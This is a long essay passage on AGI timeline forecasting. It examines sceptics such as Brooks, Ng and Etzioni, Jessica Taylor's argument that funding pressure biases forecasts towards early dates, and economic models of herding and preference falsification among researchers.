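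Much of the evidence in this essay is now out of date. Current models can answer all of the Frisbee questions. Brooks also wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, but models now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. He said that machine learning needed a custom learning structure for each new problem, but one model now handles law, chemistry and code. Brooks was describing AI in 2017 and gave no date by which it would overcome these limits, but he offered them as reasons to think AGI was very far off, and AI overcame them in nine years.

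His warning about exponentials has proved half right. No law guarantees further progress, and a curve that has risen for a decade can flatten. But he went on to treat deep learning as a single jump, and it kept improving.

The warning about demonstrations has held up better. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, January 2026) makes much the same complaint about modern benchmarks. Developers know the test questions in advance, or at least what they are like, and end up tuning their models to them. Any fixed test also measures only a small part of intelligence. A high score is therefore still weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person.

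### Mars and the survey of Fellows

In March 2015 Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He accepted that Mars might be overcrowded in hundreds of years, but he didn't think it was productive to work on that yet.

Ng was talking about danger, but his comparison depends on a timeline. Leaving the problems of human-level AI to later generations is sensible if it is hundreds of years away, but not if it is twenty years away. In the joke, Ng assumes the long timeline without arguing for it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, answered that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. People were already trying to build human-level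 AI, whereas Mars was not about to become overpopulated.

Ng's public scepticism now covers a much shorter period than his remark about Mars did. He opens the January 2026 letter by asking whether this will be the year of AGI. He objects to companies that talk of reaching AGI "within a few quarters", and to chief executives who plan for AI to be more capable in one or two years than he thinks at all likely.

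Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to replace jokes with data. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for long records of important work in AI. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

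Eighty Fellows replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in the same magazine in November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked the Fellows when superintelligence would arrive but had reported their answers as if he had asked whether it was dangerous. A Fellow who feared superintelligence but expected it in thirty years would have been counted as agreeing with Etzioni. Bostrom's argument for taking the danger seriously also did not depend on superintelligence being close.

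The survey isn't very good evidence about timelines either. "More than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 2500, and more than two thirds of the Fellows chose it. Superintelligence is also a much higher bar than human-level AI, so a Fellow could have expected human-level AI in twenty years and still chosen that answer. The survey does show that in 2016 very few of the Fellows who answered expected superintelligence within 25 years. They answered anonymously, so no colleague could have punished them for a different answer. This favours the view that most of the field's senior people were quiet because they were doubtful. However, 20 of the 80 answered "never", which is a very strong claim.

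### Rutherford and claims of "never"

Russell likes to answer such claims with a story from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day. Annoyed, he went for a walk in London and thought of the neutron chain reaction, the process that powers nuclear reactors and atomic bombs.

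Szilard had only an idea, and he didn't know which element would make it work. Physicists needed another nine years to build a reactor. Russell also picked this case because it is striking, and nuclear fusion, where optimists have been wrong for decades, is a possible counterexample. But the story shows how an expert's denial can go wrong. Rutherford knew more about atoms than almost anyone, yet this helped him very little in predicting how soon somebody would have the missing idea.

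The same problem affects Brooks's argument. If nobody saw deep learning coming, nobody can know that the next such advance is a century away. Unpredictable breakthroughs are a reason to spread a forecast's probability over a wide range of dates, early as well as late.

Brooks's own forecasts were late and quite specific. When the writer Martin Ford asked 18 people in AI for a date for AGI, their average was 2099, and Brooks gave 2200. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks wrote that he wished he had said 2300, the year he was by then using in talks. He cited Chris Urmson, who had led Google's driverless car project and expected such cars to spread onto the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks argued that a machine with human-level intelligence could surely drive a car, so AGI must take at least that long, and he thought it would take much longer.

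This argument only works if the two dates measure the same thing. Urmson was talking about how long driverless cars would take to spread, and a reader pointed out in the comments that he expected the first small deployments within five years. Brooks replied that those cars would run in limited areas and wouldn't be fully autonomous. That's fair, but he is still using the decades a technology needs to spread as a lower bound on when somebody will first build one.

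The field's record of failure doesn't support his date of 2300 either. Someone in 2017 who knew only that people had been trying and failing to build human-level AI since 1956 could estimate the odds with Laplace's rule of succession. After n years of failure, the rule puts the chance that the next m years will all be failures too at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With 61 years of failure, that is 62/72, or 86%, for the next ten years, and 62/345, or 18%, for the 283 years to 2300. The formula is crude, because it treats every year alike and ignores everything else people know about the problem. Still, it shows that sixty years of failure is decent evidence against AGI in the next decade but hardly any evidence that AGI is centuries away.

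If the penalty for weak forecasts was quality control, it should have fallen on weak predictions that human-level AI was far off as well as on weak predictions that it was near. There is little sign that it did. Brooks sat on AAAI's 2025 panel and chaired the chapter of its report on exaggerated claims, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, which covers only overstatement. Of the people who answered the chapter's survey questions, 78% wanted the field to counter hype by fact-checking claims about AI, but no question covered fact-checking denials. A majority also supported a public record of predictions about AI's capabilities, with regular checks on their accuracy. That would be much fairer quality control, because the record would include predictions that a capability would not arrive by 2025 as well as predictions that it would.

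Critics of hype can be careless with evidence too. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on hype among AI researchers, criticizes the media and some researchers for claiming without foundation that AGI is close. To support this, it cites a 2017 survey in which researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machines within about 45 years.

A defender of the uneven penalty could say that false claims of early arrival do more damage because people base investments and career choices on them. Ng reports that some high-school students now avoid certain subjects because they think AGI will make those subjects pointless. But a false "not for centuries" also does harm if it persuades people not to prepare, and nobody has compared the two harms.

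### Whether AGI is a sensible goal

The objection that AGI has no agreed definition has lasted longer than objections about what machines can't do. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) give the fullest recent version in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper for a leading machine learning conference. They decline to define AGI because their point is that people disagree about what it means.

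They name six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus.** People use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- **Supercharging bad science.** Vague concepts make experiments hard to refute, and let researchers present what they stumbled on as something they had set out to test.
- **Presuming value-neutrality.** Researchers treat a choice as technical when it depends on values, such as which abilities should count as intelligence.
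- **Goal lottery.** Luck or money picks the goal. OpenAI publicly defines AGI by economically valuable work, and in 2024 reporters found that it and Microsoft had agreed on a threshold of $100 billion in profits.
- **Generality debt.** Developers rely on a system being general so that they can put off deciding what it is for.
- **Normalized exclusion.** Researchers set goals without the people whom the technology will affect, or the disciplines that already study intelligence.

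The first two matter most for timelines. If a forecaster can decide afterwards what AGI meant, no result can prove the forecast wrong. The profit threshold shows how far a definition can drift, because a company could reach it by selling a lot of fairly narrow software.

A forecaster can avoid this by naming a test in advance. Ng proposes one in which a judge gives a computer several days of remote work, such as training as a call centre operator and then taking calls. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human, and its makers don't know beforehand what the work will be. People may disagree about whether this is the right test, but a date for passing it would be a real forecast. The lack of an agreed definition is therefore a good reason to reject vague timelines but not specific ones.

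Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that better definitions might help, but think people attach so many hopes to "intelligence" and "generality" that careful definitions won't stop them from projecting what they like onto AGI. They would also rather have researchers pursue many specific goals than one grand one. Both arguments are about what the field should aim for, so someone could accept them and still expect a company to build AGI by 2030.

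The history of deep learning is awkward for anyone who trusts the field's quality control. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades while industry put its money into expert systems. The researchers' reasons turned out to be mistaken, and part of the cause was gatekeeping against unpopular ideas by people who presumably thought they were upholding standards.

### What 76% of respondents doubted

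Sceptics often quote a figure from the same AAAI report. In its survey, 76% of those who answered thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The survey had 475 respondents, according to AAAI. Two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

The result probably came from far fewer people than the 475 researchers reported by TechSpot and others. Respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions on. About 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, 36% those on hype, and 55% those on reasoning. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% figure is based on roughly 150 to 260 people who chose that topic.

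Fortune (2025) contrasted the figure with forecasts by the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said that AGI could come as early as 2026. It also quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling up language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. The question was about a method and had no date in it, so the figure does not show that the researchers rejected short timelines, although Fortune's comparison makes it look that way. A respondent could think both that scaling will fail and that somebody will find the missing idea in five years.

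Russell, for example, contributed to the report and told *New Scientist* that the vast investments in scaling had always seemed to him misplaced. He also tells the story about Rutherford, and is one of the best-known advocates of preparing for machines more capable than people.

The 76% will be hard to prove wrong. "Current approaches" meant those of late 2024 or early 2025, and developers have changed their training methods since. If they reach AGI, a respondent can say that it took something new. In a forum summary of the report, van der Weij highlighted another result that is better evidence of what researchers want. When asked to choose, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

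### Forecasts and plans

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, teaches a graduate seminar on the history of forecasting, and in November 2026 he devoted one class to forecasts of doom. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) compared warnings about AI with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that used a computer model to warn that growth would end in collapse. He complains that in both cases people extend an exponential curve until it reaches disaster, then use charts and simulations to make their fears look objective. He traces the ideas in *The Limits to Growth* to Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which forecast that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. The psychologist Steven Pinker has drawn similar comparisons between warnings about AI and past scares.

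Ehrlich was wrong, but *The Limits to Growth* is a weaker example of a failed forecast. Its standard scenario put the collapse in the twenty-first century, so it is too early to call it a failure. Recht also says that climate activists use the same kind of language and simulations, and he has more sympathy for them. If sound and unsound forecasts can look alike, we can't tell from the resemblance which kind the AI forecasts are.

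Recht also argues that scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which describes AI overtaking people within a few years, are "design documents, not forecasts". They draw on conversations with engineers and on speeches by executives and investors, and they describe what the companies want to build and have trillions of dollars to build. This is a good reason not to treat them as independent confirmation of what the companies say. But a plan with that much money behind it is also evidence about what will happen. Recht himself says that engineers with enough resources can force the world to look the way they want. If he's right, short timelines are more plausible than the famines Ehrlich predicted, which no company was trying to bring about.

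### The pace of social change

The sceptical arguments most likely to hold up in 2026 are those that don't depend on AI being weak. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology, but they doubt that its capabilities will set the pace of change in society. They expect the speed at which people and organisations can adapt to matter more, and they contrast this view with company heads' predictions of a century of progress in a few years. Two of them had already argued for treating AI like electricity or the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

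Brooks had made a similar point in 2017, as the last of the seven errors he listed. He had seen factory computers still running Windows 3.0, released in 1990. New factories still used controllers that imitate electrical relays, a design from 1968, and even Tesla was advertising for technicians to maintain them. He noted that a German team had driven a van by computer for 20 kilometres on a motorway in 1987, and guessed that real deployment of driverless cars might come four to six decades later, between 2027 and 2047. This was a little too pessimistic, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, although people still drive nearly all cars.

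Software can spread much faster than cars, as Brooks himself said, because releasing a new version costs almost nothing. Chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people within three years. But using a chatbot is easier than reorganising a hospital around one, and Kapoor and colleagues are mostly talking about that kind of reorganisation. They also consider it an open question whether AI will come to improve itself. Self-improvement could bring new capabilities sooner without making organisations adapt any faster.

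Brooks was right not to list slow deployment among the errors that distort forecasts of AGI itself. Slow deployment greatly affects when machines will actually be doing most intellectual work, but not when a machine will first be able to do it. A researcher could reasonably expect that ability within five years and still expect its widespread use to take at least thirty.

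## The view that money rewards forecasts of early arrival

Some critics think researchers had more reason to forecast AGI too early than to keep quiet about it. A founder who says AGI is ten years away can raise more money than one who says fifty, so people who want that money have a reason to believe in short timelines, whether or not they notice it.

The fullest early version of this argument is *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019) by Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She opens with an AI organisation that thought AGI would probably arrive within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them might help someone build it sooner. A colleague called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it. One reader guessed that she meant MIRI, and added that the whole industry oversold itself. Much of Uber's appeal to investors,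 for example, came from short timelines for driverless cars.

Despite her title, Taylor thought most people were mainly deceiving themselves rather than lying, and that many were sincerely confused. She claimed that social and political pressures push estimates towards early dates, and that the effect was large. She cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years. She didn't deny that deep learning was a major advance, that it might change the world within 20 years through narrow uses, or that AGI mattered in the long run. She wasn't certain that AGI would take more than 20 years, and she allowed that some researchers might have private evidence that it wouldn't, though she thought this unlikely. She also thought experts should still judge technical arguments on their merits.

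### Why a near date is worth more

A project leader who asks for a lot of money has to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if AI is possible soon. Suppose an investor gives a company a 1% chance of building AGI, values success at $10 trillion, and discounts future money by 15% a year. The company is then worth about $25 billion today if success would come in ten years, but only $1.5 billion if it would come in thirty. A founder who persuades the investor to expect success in ten years instead of thirty therefore raises the company's value about 16-fold, even though its chance of success stays the same.

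Taylor's example is the Human Brain Project. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. Taylor overstates the project's European Union funding at €1.3 billion. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, funders promised the project €1 billion and it received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU.

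That is still a lot of money for a project whose founder made a promise that many neuroscientists doubted. But we can't tell from one funded project whether the promise was the reason for the money. The EU chose the project partly to boost European industry, and in the same year it backed research on graphene, a form of carbon. Markram's forecast also provoked scepticism that helped get the project into trouble in its first year.

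Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether AGI companies had profited in this way. One thought talk of building AGI soon was a key reason Google bought DeepMind and Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI. Another replied that very little of the money for deep learning came from hype about AGI, since the people at the top still thought of AI as separate programs for separate tasks. This commenter added that before DeepMind and OpenAI had impressive results, hardly anyone outside Ray Kurzweil's following would seriously discuss AGI within a lifetime. The second account better fits the confusion of the venture capitalists Hassabis met in 2010, because a forecast of early AGI attracts money only from investors who find it believable, and few did then.

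### Fear of a rival

A researcher can also raise money by saying that someone else is about to succeed. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to create AI by running logical inference on many processors at once. Americans feared that Japan would overtake their computer industry. Companies formed a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and the Defense Department began a large programme whose aims included self-driving tanks.

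The Japanese project cost about $400 million and missed many of its goals. As it ended in 1992, some American computer scientists told the *New York Times* privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat from Japan to get more support from their own government. This is the best evidence in Taylor's essay because it comes from inside the profession, although the scientists were anonymous and talking about other people. The project still trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers, according to Thayer Watkins of San José State University, who draws on the same article. The American programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, spent a billion dollars of public money and also failed to meet its own goals, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies.

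Taylor had heard people make a similar argument in conversations about AI risk, that others, such as DeepMind or China, would soon build AGI carelessly, so "we" had to build it first. This argument can attract funding for a project that is itself progressing slowly, because the urgency comes from the rival. She compared it to the "missile gap", the false Cold War belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear weapons, which she called a lie by the US Air Force. A commenter objected that the source she cited described an intelligence failure that politicians exploited. That makes the missile gap a poor example of a lie, but perhaps a better comparison with AI, since people can profit from a fear they sincerely hold.

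### Secret reasons

Taylor's complaint about secrecy is harder to settle, because honest and dishonest organisations would give the same reason for it. A well-regarded person in AI risk had discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments, on the grounds that getting people to think about them might bring AGI sooner.

Several commenters defended this kind of caution. A researcher who expects AGI soon because two techniques would work well together can't explain the forecast without giving everyone the idea of combining them. Even a strategy can reveal technical facts. One commenter recalled that the United States had justified the Space Shuttle with projected savings that were plainly unrealistic. The Soviets assumed it must have a secret use and built a copy to be ready when they found out what the use was.

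Another commenter suggested, as a compromise, that a forecaster publish the full probabilities and say how much of the forecast rests on secret technical reasons and how much on ordinary ones, such as how long similar technologies have taken. Outsiders still couldn't examine the secret reasons, but they could check the forecast against events and learn how far to trust the forecaster next time.

Secrecy matters less now that there is so much public evidence. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) grants that the debate over timelines long lacked an empirical basis, and that a cautious person might therefore have favoured long timelines ten or even five years ago. He doubts that caution is still a reason to favour them.

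### Dreyfus, Marcus and the demand for a solution

In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, attacked AI research in the paper "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", published by the RAND Corporation. Seymour Papert dismissed a third of it as gossip, and Herbert Simon resented seeing RAND's name on "that garbage". Dreyfus remembered that his colleagues in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him because he thought the others were being childish.

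Papert and Simon were rude, but they were at least responding to the paper. Refusing to eat with Dreyfus was stigma, because no better argument could have ended it. The evidence for it is unusually strong, since Weizenbaum, who reported it, opposed Dreyfus's views and was criticising a group he belonged to. The stigma seems to have followed whichever opinion was out of favour, since the field shunned Dreyfus in the 1960s for doubting that machines would soon think, and forty years later Nilsson expected colleagues to laugh at the opposite view.

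Taylor thought a milder version persisted in the treatment of Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher. In 2012 Marcus had written in the *New Yorker* that deep learning was important but had no obvious way to perform logical inference or represent causes. In 2018 he tweeted an article in which Yoshua Bengio seemed to agree. Zachary Lipton, a professor of AI, asked where Marcus's concrete solutions were. Yann LeCun replied that he and Bengio were at least trying to fix the problem. Steven Hansen, a DeepMind scientist, said Marcus should make his case in papers for NeurIPS instead of magazine articles.

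Taylor inferred a rule that nobody may criticise a route to AGI without proposing another. Under such a rule, every criticism would come with a new reason to expect AGI soon, and no critic could simply say that no known route works.

The men Taylor quoted are poor examples of money rewarding forecasts of early arrival. LeCun was telling the public at the time that truly intelligent machines were very far off. Lipton replied in the comments that she had taken him slightly out of context, and that he was considerably more sceptical about AGI than Marcus, who he said liked to speak rosily of AGI in the fairly near term. Another commenter thought people had objected to Marcus's tweet because he seemed to claim he had said it all first. Taylor apologised to Lipton and added notes to the essay, but she still maintained that these habits of criticism help belief in short timelines survive, even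 when the critics don't hold it. That is possible, but a dispute over credit is weak evidence for it.

### The replies to Taylor

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, objected to the words "lie" and "scam" for what might be honest reports of biased reasoning. Taylor answered that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not the person running it knows what it is. Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about timelines, but said that most people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at non-profits, and that many of those Taylor criticised were professors. Showing that executives are biased also doesn't show that AGI is far away.

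He also thought that people on each side of a dispute tend to feel uniquely silenced. He argued that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about the pressures that favour long timelines, or about the biases of either American political party. Taylor denied that the essay would be equally persuasive, but she accepted that there was also pressure towards mainstream opinions, including medium and long timelines. Neither of them had measured which pressure was stronger.

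Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thought the pressure in AI research favored long timelines. They were the dominant view, she wrote, while people associated short timelines with hype. Many researchers, especially those who had lived through the AI winters, feared that the field would lose its credibility and funding if a bubble burst, and they regarded long timelines as more scientifically respectable. Because she wrote this in 2019, it is better evidence of the stigma than most founders' later recollections.

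Krakovna listed eminent researchers who had said that AGI was far away. One of her links was to a December 2018 article whose headline reported Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis as saying that AGI was nowhere close. Google had owned DeepMind for almost five years by then, so Hassabis had less need to predict that AGI was near than a founder looking for investors would.

Money could also favour long timelines. As another commenter pointed out, a researcher can say that AGI is far off but that narrow AI will have profound uses, and so get most of the benefit of seeming important while avoiding awkward questions about what AGI might do. That position suited professors in 2019. Krakovna and Taylor may both have been right about different people, because a founder needs money this year, while a professor who expects to spend thirty years in the field has more to lose from another AI winter.

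Sarah Constantin, one of the commenters who had worried about such a crash, returned to the thread six years later and wrote that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. She thought the boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that people drastically underrated AI, although "AGI" may have been the wrong word for what was coming. Taylor's claim about incentives could still be true, because a biased forecaster can be right, but someone who ignored everyone with a financial motive would have dismissed a claim that Constantin later judged correct.

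A discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying on a 2023 podcast that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. His company needed investors, but his forecast was about right. He later forecast a much more capable system, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", for possibly 2026 or 2027. The accuracy of the first forecast is not enough reason to accept the second.

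### Warnings as advertising

Taylor wrote mainly about promises. Other critics say that warnings of catastrophe sell AI too, because a machine that could end the world must be very powerful.

In 2025 the AI Now Institute argued that the prospect of AGI was central to AI companies' sales pitch and kept money flowing into chips and data centres. One of its examples of AGI's appeal was Ilya Sutskever's new company, which investors valued at $30 billion within a year of his leaving OpenAI. The institute overstated how bold the companies are. It said they constantly promise AGI within months or weeks, but the public claim it quoted was "as little as two years".

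AI Now adds that arguments about existential risk "often have the same effect", making flawed systems look all-powerful and encouraging the idea of an arms race with China. This claim is mostly about the warnings' effects, and it could be true even if everyone who gives them is sincere.

In their book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin", because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable and will turn out well if people handle it properly. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) repeat the passage in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* and describe the warnings as ultimately the big technology companies' narrative. But they also write that a subculture in the industry "fervently believes" it is building a machine god. If so, much of the talk is sincere, even if it helps sales.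 Their stronger objection, which applies whoever gives the warning, is that there is little or no evidence for the catastrophes themselves.

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, says in Barfield (2025), *Startups and academics clash*, that companies have a financial motive for what they say about AI, because they have made big investments that have to pay off. In his paraphrase, they tell the public that AI is so dangerous that only they can operate it, which leaves everyone dependent on them. By 2026 this accusation was common in the press.

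### Forecasters with nothing to sell

Several people have held short timelines when they had no product to sell, which is evidence that these forecasts are not only marketing. I. J. Good gave near dates in 1959 and 1970, when there was no AGI industry. Legg settled on 2028 about a decade before he had a company. Money can't have led him to that forecast, though it may be part of why journalists interview him rather than a more cautious researcher.

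Kersting's account explains Hinton and Bengio less well, because neither needs investors to believe that AGI is near. Barfield names them as prominent exceptions to academic scepticism, and Hinton left Google in 2023 before giving his best-known warnings.

People with no product to sell can still have an incentive to forecast early arrival. In the first post of her newsletter, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls the old case for short timelines, which held that if very advanced AI might be 10 or 20 years away, people should start at once to fund safety research, build international agreement and improve companies' security. The organisations that do such work benefit if others accept this argument. One of Taylor's commenters thought universities and think tanks had even more reason than businesses to call a new technology dangerous, because they sell advice about it. But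 they gain much less than a founder does, and a think tank can also sell advice on AI's effects over the next fifty years.

Warnings can also cost companies money. AI Now blames them for increasingly aggressive export controls, which may help American AI developers against Chinese rivals but deprive chip makers such as Nvidia of customers in China. The politicians who have taken up the warnings are not obvious allies of the industry. Bender and colleagues complain of a coalition that ranges from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders, and Sanders has hosted a panel on AI as an existential threat. A company that wanted its product to sound powerful could have called it powerful without giving its opponents a reason to restrict it.

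That is decent evidence that marketing is not the whole explanation, but companies can misjudge their advertising, and a warning that was useful in 2023 may be a liability in 2026. The timing of OpenAI's first warning is stronger evidence, because OpenAI was then a non-profit with nothing to sell, although it did want donors and staff. In its 2015 founding announcement, it said that human-level AI could do society great damage "if built or used incorrectly". AI Now quotes this line as an example of fear and promise used together.

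### How to tell whether money changed beliefs

Even if everyone with money at stake gave early dates, there would be at least three possible reasons. They might be exaggerating in public, the money might have changed their minds, or they might have believed in short timelines before they joined an AI company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, suggested the last reason to Barfield, saying that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work for the companies betting on those techniques.

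Exaggeration is the easiest to test for. Researchers could ask executives for confidential forecasts, with a prize for accuracy, and compare these with what they tell investors. Later dates in the confidential forecasts would show that money had changed what the executives said without changing their beliefs.

Detecting a change in belief requires following the same people over time. Suppose that, in a confidential survey, researchers about to join AI companies give 2045 as their middle date for AGI, while similar researchers who stay at universities give 2055. Two years later, the company researchers say 2035 and the university researchers say 2050. The initial ten-year gap predates the jobs, so they can't have caused it. Both groups saw the same public news, which presumably moved the university researchers' date by five years. The company researchers' date moved by ten, so their jobs might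 account for the other five.

Something other than money could still explain those five years. People inside a company see unreleased models, and they hear their colleagues' opinions every day. A better comparison would include outside evaluators who see the same models but own no shares, and employees with very different amounts of stock. If the evaluators moved their dates just as far, the cause was probably information. If the employees with the most stock moved their dates the most, Taylor would have much better evidence than she had in 2019.

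Changes in forecasts over time offer a rougher test that needs no confidential data. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, short timelines gained support after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, in late 2024 and early 2025. Scepticism returned later in 2025, and then in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. AI companies wanted investment throughout this period, so their need for money can't easily explain why forecasts moved in both directions, though it could still have made all the forecasts a few years too early.

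## Did researchers privately expect more than they said?

If a taboo kept researchers quiet, many of them should have privately expected human-level AI sooner than they would say in public. On the sceptical view, there should be no such gap. If money was the stronger pressure, the gap should run the other way, with people giving earlier dates in public than they believed.

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants or believes because of social pressure. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, he used the idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe seemed secure until 1989 and then fell within months. Citizens who hated the government praised it in public, which made opposition look rarer and more dangerous to others. Silence can have the same effect, so a gap between what people believe and what they say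 can last a long time.

Pluralistic ignorance is a mistake about what other people think, and preference falsification doesn't require one. Someone who hates a dictator may know that the neighbours do too, and still keep quiet for fear of the police. AI researchers had only each other to fear, so if most of them had privately taken AGI seriously and known this about each other, they would have had little reason to hide it. Pluralistic ignorance is therefore necessary to explain a silent majority, but members of a minority could have kept quiet because they were right about what their colleagues would think.

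### When it pays to say nothing

A researcher can have reason to stay silent without being afraid or mistaken. Suppose that a researcher who predicts AGI within ten years gains G if it arrives and loses L if it doesn't, and that staying silent has a payoff of zero. If the researcher thinks the probability is p, the expected payoff from speaking is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(G + L).

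If G and L are equal, the threshold is one half, so a researcher who believes there is a 25% chance of AGI within ten years says nothing, even though a chance that high is very important. If a hundred researchers all believe this, the public hears no early forecasts and, without anyone having lied, may conclude that experts put the chance near zero.

The threshold also depends on who is speaking. A professor who would lose three times as much from a false alarm as he would gain from a correct forecast needs to be 75% sure before publicly predicting near-term AGI. A founder who would gain nine times as much from being right as she would lose from being wrong needs to be only 10% sure. If both put the chance at 25%, only the founder would make the prediction.

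L is a penalty for being wrong, which a sceptic could defend as quality control, whereas stigma penalises researchers for speaking at all. If speaking carries an extra penalty c whether or not AGI arrives, the probability of AGI above which a researcher gains by speaking rises to (L + c)/(G + L), where G is the reward for being right. With G and L both equal to 2 and c equal to 1, this threshold is 75% instead of 50%. Once c is as large as G, even a researcher who is certain AGI will arrive gains nothing by speaking.

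This arithmetic assumes the researcher must either predict AGI or keep quiet. Saying "25%" would be more honest than either, but listeners may remember only that the researcher predicted AGI. They also can't tell from a single outcome whether 25% was a good estimate.

### Following the crowd

Economists have studied a similar problem among managers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore good information of their own. This can be rational for the manager even though it is bad for society.

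In their model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which he or she is. A smart manager gets useful information about the investment, while a dumb one gets noise that looks just like it. Employers see what both managers did and how the investment turned out, and use this to judge whether each one is smart.

Scharfstein and Stein assumed that smart managers tend to make the same errors because they see the same things. If a second manager contradicts the first, employers become more suspicious of both. If both make the same mistake, they may both be smart but unlucky. The second manager therefore copies the first, even when his own information suggests he shouldn't. Similarly, a researcher who says AGI is forty years off is safe if everyone else says so too, but one who says ten would have nobody to share the blame with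 if the forecast were wrong.

Ten years later, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in a comment on the article that managers who want to look right will usually herd, even if smart managers don't make the same errors. In the simplest version of the model, such a manager goes along with whatever seems more likely than not, taking into account what everyone already believes.

The same reasoning could keep a whole field from sharing its evidence. Suppose researchers all start by thinking there is a 20% chance that AGI will come soon, and each then gets some private evidence, which points the right way 70% of the time. Someone whose evidence points to "soon" should now put the chance at about 37%. That is still less than half, so if researchers want to look right, they will all say "not soon", whatever their evidence. If AGI is coming soon, about 70 in every 100 researchers have evidence of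 it. Pooling their evidence would make them practically certain, but since all 100 say "not soon", they learn nothing from one another.

Researchers with good reputations may be less likely to hide what they expect. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a study of stock analysts, uses a model in which experts with a high reputation herd less, because they trust their own information more and can better survive a mistake. The study tests the model by comparing analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability. If AI researchers are like stock analysts, students and junior staff were hiding the most, and Etzioni's anonymous survey of distinguished Fellows would have missed them.

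Herding is hard to detect from behavior alone. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001), a review for the International Monetary Fund, distinguishes it from "spurious herding", where people act alike because they have the same information. If interest rates rise, for example, many investors sell their shares without copying anyone. Likewise, AI researchers had all heard about the same failed promises, and each could have concluded independently that AGI was far away. Bikhchandani and Sharma think it may be impossible to tell the two apart, partly because economists rarely have data on what investors expected.

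Asking people what they expect would help, but it can miss information cascades, a kind of herding in which people follow the crowd because they sincerely take its behaviour as evidence. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe investors who decide in turn, each with a weak private hint about whether an investment is good. Once one side outnumbers the other by two, the next investor should ignore his own hint and join the majority, and so should everyone after him. If each hint is right 55% of the time, the crowd ends up making the wrong choice about 43% of the time, hardly better than the 45% for one person deciding alone.

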